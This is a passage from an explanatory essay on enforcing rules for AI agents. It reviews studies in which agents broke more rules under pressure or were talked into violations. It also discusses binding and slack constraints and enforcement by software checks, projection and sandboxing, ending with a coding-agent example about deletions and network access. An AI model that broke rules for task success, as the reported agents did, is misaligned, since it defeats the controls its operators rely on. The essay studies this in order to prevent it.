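| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% → 32.8% | 12.2% → 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% → 32.2% | 13.1% → 9.2% |

All five models followed fewer rules under pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success, but only two of the five succeeded more often. The other three also succeeded less often, which could just mean that the high-pressure tasks were harder. "Pressure" combined urgent language with rules that blocked the goal, so the averages cannot separate the effects of the two. All five models are much less capable than current ones.

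Asking the agent to review its plan for violations did not help. GPT-4o followed 52.9% of the rules under pressure with this step and 54.5% without it. Separating the planning part of the system from the urgent messages and failed attempts helped a little. GPT-4o then followed 56.1% of the rules, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 46.8% to 55.8%.

A later paper from the same group, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, repeats the main figures, so it is not independent evidence, but it adds a model of the decision. The agent picks the action with the lowest loss, where

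loss = P × (probability of failing the task) + λ if the action breaks a rule.

P is the pressure, which rises as the remaining work grows relative to the remaining resources, and λ is a fixed penalty. Jiang and colleagues predict that the agent breaks the rule once P exceeds λ. They describe the equations as conceptual and do not measure either quantity.

The stated condition is exact only if the agent is certain to fail by complying and certain to succeed by breaking the rule. In general, the agent breaks the rule when P times the resulting drop in the probability of failure exceeds λ. Suppose P is 3 and λ is 2. For the traveller who can reach Tokyo in time only by air, the drop is 1, so the gain from flying is 3 and the agent books the flight. If trains fail 30% of the time and flights 10%, the drop is 0.2, so the gain is 0.6 and the agent takes the train.

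With this correction, the model fits both sets of experiments. Urgency has little effect when a permitted route works about as well as a forbidden one, but a large effect when no permitted route can succeed.

### Rules that software can check

In many commercial settings, a program could check each of the agent's actions against the rules before carrying it out. An airline's software, for example, could refuse to cancel a flight the customer has already taken, so the airline would not have to rely on the model to remember that rule. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) added such checks to three existing benchmarks. In the ordinary version, the agent received the rules as text, and the software recorded violations without preventing them. In the other version, the software rejected any action that broke a rule and returned an error message.

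| Agent and task | Runs with a violation, rules as text only | Success, rules as text only | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, airline bookings | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5, airline bookings | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5, assistant in a car | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-5, medical records | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to talk the medical agent into breaking a rule, violations rose to 62%, and to 78% when the agent had more general tools. The counts may be somewhat too high for the airline and medical tasks, because they include runs where the agent could not supply the information needed to check a rule. With the checks on, the software prevented every violation of the rules it covered, regardless of the agent's own tendencies.

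Success did not fall in any comparison. The gains for the car assistant and the medical agent were statistically significant, but the two airline gains were not, which is unsurprising with only 50 airline tasks. Since a check cannot raise the best attainable result, the improvement must come from stopping mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent learns from the error message what was wrong with the action, so it can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

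These rules therefore seem to have been slack, or nearly so, by the benchmarks' measure of success. Agents still broke them in at least a fifth of the runs, probably often by mistake.

Hong and colleagues estimate that a program could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements they examined, and all but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. A language model wrote most of the medical requirements, so the share may differ for a hospital's own rules. The remaining requirements concerned things like tone, invented facts and common sense. An airline agent that may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks has to judge what counts as asking. The company could instead require the customer to reply with exactly the word "compensation", which a program can check, but this would turn away most customers who ask in their own words.

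## Telling which kind of constraint one has, and choosing how to enforce it

How much protection a rule needs depends partly on what an agent would gain by breaking it. A developer can measure this by removing the rule, varying the limit, and seeing where the agent's behaviour settles, and can repeat the tests whenever the agent becomes more capable.

### Removing the rule

The developer trains one agent with the rule and another without it, taking equal care over both, and compares their rewards and violations.

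| The agent without the rule | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Earns clearly more and breaks the rule | Binding |
| Earns the same and hardly ever breaks the rule | Slack, and reward alone may be enough to keep the agent compliant |
| Earns the same but often breaks the rule | Slack, but reward does not discourage violations |
| Earns clearly less | None, because removing a rule cannot lower the best attainable reward, so this agent trained badly |

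*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar comparison to choose the penalty with the fewest violations among those whose return is not clearly below the return without a penalty. In a task where a simulated car drives to goals, no tested penalty qualified, which suggests the constraint was binding there.

The comparison can miss violations that the agent never discovers. A developer can avoid this problem by writing a violating solution by hand, as Shen did for the request cap, and checking whether it scores higher than any compliant solution could.

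An average can also hide the few tasks on which breaking a rule helps. If breaking a rule would turn failure into success on one task in 1,000, removing the rule raises the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Some rules, such as a ban on deleting a company's live database, are too dangerous to remove on the live system, so the trial belongs in a simulator or on a disposable copy. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that an agent learning in the real environment has to visit harmful states to learn to avoid them.

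An inaccurate simulator can make a slack rule look binding. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) describes a policy that got stuck in the real world because it used a shortcut that worked only in simulation. If such a shortcut crosses a forbidden region, the ban lowers reward in the simulator but not in the real world. It is more dangerous when a binding rule looks slack. If a real network contains a poorly secured server that the simulated one lacks, a ban on using other machines may look slack in the simulator but be binding in practice.

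### Varying the limit

The next step is to estimate the shadow price by training agents under several limits and dividing each change in return by the change in the limit. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) did this in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, using a competition to control heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The competition's score is a weighted sum of discomfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2).

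Loosening the control of room temperatures reduced the weighted energy and carbon penalty by about 0.15 for each extra unit of discomfort. The comfort requirement is therefore binding for a controller that minimizes only energy and carbon. Under the full score it is roughly slack, because each unit of discomfort adds a penalty of 0.6, more than the 0.15 it saves. If the score weighted discomfort below 0.15, a controller that sometimes let rooms get uncomfortable would do better than one that never did.

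A slope measured at one limit may be a poor estimate of the slope at another. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested twelve penalty weights on a simulated house with a heat pump. They measured discomfort in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfort band. At moderate weights, avoiding a kelvin-hour took 0.0004 to 0.003 kilowatt-hours per square metre. Between the largest weight and the strictest controllers, it took 0.07 to 0.39.

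The tested limits should therefore cover the range that the developer might use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied the same cost limit of 20 to a set of tasks. Agents with an ordinary multiplier earned 23.5 when driving to goals but only 1.8 when pushing a box and 2.6 when pressing buttons. Training a separate agent for every limit takes a lot of computation, but *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a method for training one agent that can run under different limits without retraining.

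The true frontier is concave, so once it goes flat, loosening the limit further would add no reward. A measured curve can also go flat because the agents failed to turn the extra allowance into reward, as happened with the hopping robot. Even the smallest loosening of a ban permits a violation, so if violations are dangerous, this step needs a simulator too.

### Seeing where behaviour settles

If a limit is binding, the costs of well-trained agents should cluster near it and shift when the limit is changed. The shift is better evidence that the limit is binding than the clustering is, because a solution can lie on a constraint's boundary even when the multiplier is zero, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes.

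The training algorithm can create the pattern by itself. The boundary-seeking method of Fan and colleagues pushes cost towards the limit even when the extra cost brings no extra reward, so its results cannot show which kind of constraint one has. Their measure of closeness is also an absolute distance, so an agent 5 units below the limit scores the same as one 5 units above it.

The developer should also look at the worst episodes, because in the *SHAPO* (2026) experiments, ordinary algorithms reduced the average cost but still left a tail of episodes with very high costs.

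### Repeating the tests

A new model, tool or environment can change the shadow price. Chen and colleagues found a penalty weight that did slightly better than a strict comfort constraint on 30 training scenarios. On 48 unseen buildings, the same weight did 3.9% worse than the strict constraint. In Phoenix, it did 11.6% worse because comfort was more expensive to maintain there.

Between full tests, the developer can count how often enforcement blocks an action. A rising count may mean that the rule has become binding, but a shield used during training can also raise the count by teaching the agent to propose unsafe actions. Repeating the tests can miss a violation that the new agent is capable of but has not found, so the hand-written violations also need updating to use the agent's new tools.

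### Enforcing slack rules

*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Rewards and penalties encourage compliance but guarantee nothing about future behaviour. A separate layer that checks each action can enforce compliance.

Encouragement can do much to make an agent follow a slack rule, because the agent gives up no reward by complying. The developer teaches the rule with examples or penalties, then uses the removal tests described earlier to check that the agent retains it. If the agent will keep learning after deployment, the tests include further training.

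How much checking is still needed depends on the harm. Reading a sample of the logs may be enough for a rule about file names, but a rule against irreversible damage needs a block. Even a block is only as reliable as the information it receives, as Marra and colleagues stress. A filter that protects every database labelled "production" will not protect a production database mislabelled "test".

### Enforcing binding rules

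A binding rule needs enforcement for as long as the agent operates, and the agent must not be able to change it. The developer can also change the reward so that violations gain nothing. *The Weakest Link* (2026) trains language models to reason under a cost limit, and in the limiting case of its method, any attempt that crosses the limit gets a return of minus infinity. This works only if some policy can comply, since otherwise every policy gets the same penalty. The paper suggests setting the limit from the costs of correct answers from a model trained on examples, so that some successful attempts are known to comply.

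Another precaution is to set the training limit below the real one. This lowers return by roughly the margin times the shadow price. For the two-speed robot, training with a limit of 20 fast steps instead of 25 lowers reward by 5 × 4 = 20 points. The margin absorbs errors, but it does not make the rule slack, so the agent could still earn more reward by exceeding the limit if enforcement ends.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the agent more cautious with a penalty that grows before it reaches the limit, much like the barrier described earlier. But caution can slow learning. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports that more pessimistic cost estimates made compliance more robust but reduced exploration.

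If training takes place in a simulator, the margin also has to cover the simulator's errors. Tangri and Calliess bound the possible difference between real and simulated cost. When both environments have the same starting states, it is at most

c_max γε/(1 − γ)²,

where c_max is the largest cost per step, γ is the discount factor and ε measures how much the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones on average. With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 9.9. The cost limits in their three experiments were 1.4, 5 and 8, so a margin that covered the worst case would be larger than the entire limit, even with a very accurate simulator.

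They therefore test each new policy before it acts in the real environment. An older policy, known to be safe, keeps running, and the method reweights its recorded costs by how likely the new policy is to take the same actions, relative to the older one. If the new policy is twice as likely as the older one to take a recorded sequence of actions, the costs that follow count double. The new policy replaces the older one only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit.

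In experiments with deliberately optimistic simulators, the method kept the risk of ever deploying an unsafe policy within its 10% target and earned more reward than the other safe methods. The guarantee assumes that the weights never reach a fixed ceiling, but in practice some did, which can make the estimated cost too low.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) combines the two precautions. Its method trains a policy under a tightened limit and then tests it on fresh data. If the upper confidence bound on the policy's risk exceeds the permitted risk, the method returns "unresolved" instead of a policy.

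### A floor under the multiplier

Some training methods weaken the penalty once the agent complies. In October 2026, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, proposed a lower bound that keeps the multiplier from fading away. Their simulated hybrid truck had to finish each trip with its battery within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. After each round of training, the multiplier changes as follows:

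- with any violation, λ ← min(λ_max, 1.03λ)
- with no violation, λ ← max(λ_min, 0.99λ).

Without the floor λ_min, 200 compliant rounds would shrink the multiplier to 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of its value, and it would take 68 rounds with violations to recover. With the reported settings, the multiplier reaches the floor after 60 compliant rounds and shrinks no further, so a later violation still brings a substantial penalty.

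Rownak and colleagues prove that if the floor is higher than the shadow price, every policy that is optimal under the penalty complies fully. Like any fixed penalty of that size, this one suits only requirements with no allowance, because it would make the two-speed robot give up all 25 of its permitted fast steps.

The experimental evidence for the floor is limited. Without a floor, the multipliers fell to between 2% and 11% of their starting values, and the policy met the battery target on all six driving routes for only 20 consecutive updates. With floors of different heights, it met the target for between 0 and 200 consecutive updates. Each variant had only one training run.

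The floor alone was also not enough. When Rownak and colleagues removed a separate reward that guided the battery towards its target, the final charge fell as much as 12 percentage points below the permitted band, even though the multipliers had risen to their maximum.

The ordinary multiplier has the opposite problem under a limit of zero, because it can only rise. In Liebeskind and colleagues' study, the house sometimes started outside the comfort band, so no controller could avoid every violation. The multiplier rose to its cap of 100 in every run, and the cap then determined how much energy the controller used. The strictest controllers still left between 4 and 13 kelvin-hours of discomfort.

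### Penalties compared with action projection

Chen and colleagues' November 2026 study also compared three ways to make a learned controller keep rooms comfortable. The first used the competition's score, which includes a fixed penalty for discomfort, as the reward. The second adjusted the penalty with a multiplier. The third used action projection, which uses a model of the building to predict which actions would keep a room within its comfort band.

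The table shows the total loss per step, with the part due to discomfort in parentheses, both in thousandths. Lower is better. The tests covered the first seven days of four scenarios not used in training.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
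| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection kept rooms comfortable from the start, while the other controllers initially caused about 150 times as much discomfort. With longer training, the multiplier gave the lowest total loss, but discomfort was still about 12 times as high as with projection. The projected controller later got worse at saving energy and carbon. Chen and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that this happened because the learning signal did not account for the projection, as in action aliasing.

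The fixed penalty failed even though it was about four times the shadow price. A large enough penalty makes compliance optimal, but an agent may still not learn to comply. Chen and colleagues suspect the signal was too diluted because all the rooms in a building shared one reward.

The results after 400,000 steps come from only two runs per method, but they suggest using projection when training in a real building, where early violations affect people, and a multiplier when training in a simulator. A developer who trains with a multiplier could add projection at deployment, although Chen and colleagues did not test that combination.

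A good enough model may also make a learned policy unnecessary. On the competition's hidden buildings, a planner that used the building model directly scored 0.0119 (lower is better). The learned controllers scored 0.0354 with the multiplier, 0.0499 with projection and 0.0585 with the fixed penalty.

### An example: four rules for a coding agent

The following figures are invented for illustration. A developer tests four rules for a coding agent, each on its own set of 1,000 tasks. For each rule, the developer compares an agent trained under the rule with one trained without it.

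| Rule | Success with the rule | Success without it | Diagnosis | Main enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deleting production data | 71% | 71% | Slack on average | No permission to delete, plus backups |
| No writing outside the repository | 70% | 71% | Probably slack | Training, plus a restriction on file access |
| At most two hours of computing time | 52% | 68% | Binding | A timer that stops the job |
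| No network access | 44% | 66% | Binding | An isolated machine |

With 1,000 tasks per condition, the margin of error for a difference in success is about 4 percentage points. The one-point difference for the repository rule could be chance, but the differences of 16 and 22 points are too large to be. The developer should read the tasks that succeeded only without the repository rule. If those tasks needed a temporary folder, for example, the rule can allow one. Training will prevent most other violations, and the restriction on file access will block the rest.

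The compute cap needs a timer that the agent cannot change. Training with a limit of 110 minutes would leave time to save the work, and the grader should score only what the agent has saved after two hours. The developer should also test other caps. If success rose to 61% with three hours and 65% with four, the third hour would add 9 percentage points and the fourth only 4, which would help the developer decide whether to loosen the cap.

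The network rule lowers the agent's success rate the most, so an instruction alone is a poor safeguard. The developer can reduce this loss by providing offline copies of software packages and documentation. If these raised success under the rule from 44% to 60%, the agent would gain 6 points from network access instead of 22. The isolation would still be necessary, and the developer should repeat the tests with each new model.

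The ban on deleting production data needs outside enforcement even though it does not appear to reduce reward. Equal success rates with and without the ban do not rule out a rare task in which the disk is full and deleting the database is the quickest way to finish. An agent can also delete data by mistake, even when it gains nothing by doing so.

Testing cannot exclude such rare events. If the agent deletes nothing in 3,000 independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. At 5,000 tasks a day, that still allows up to five deletions a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a deletion. Withdrawing the agent's permission to delete does not measurably reduce its success rate, and it also prevents deletions in situations that the tests didn't cover.
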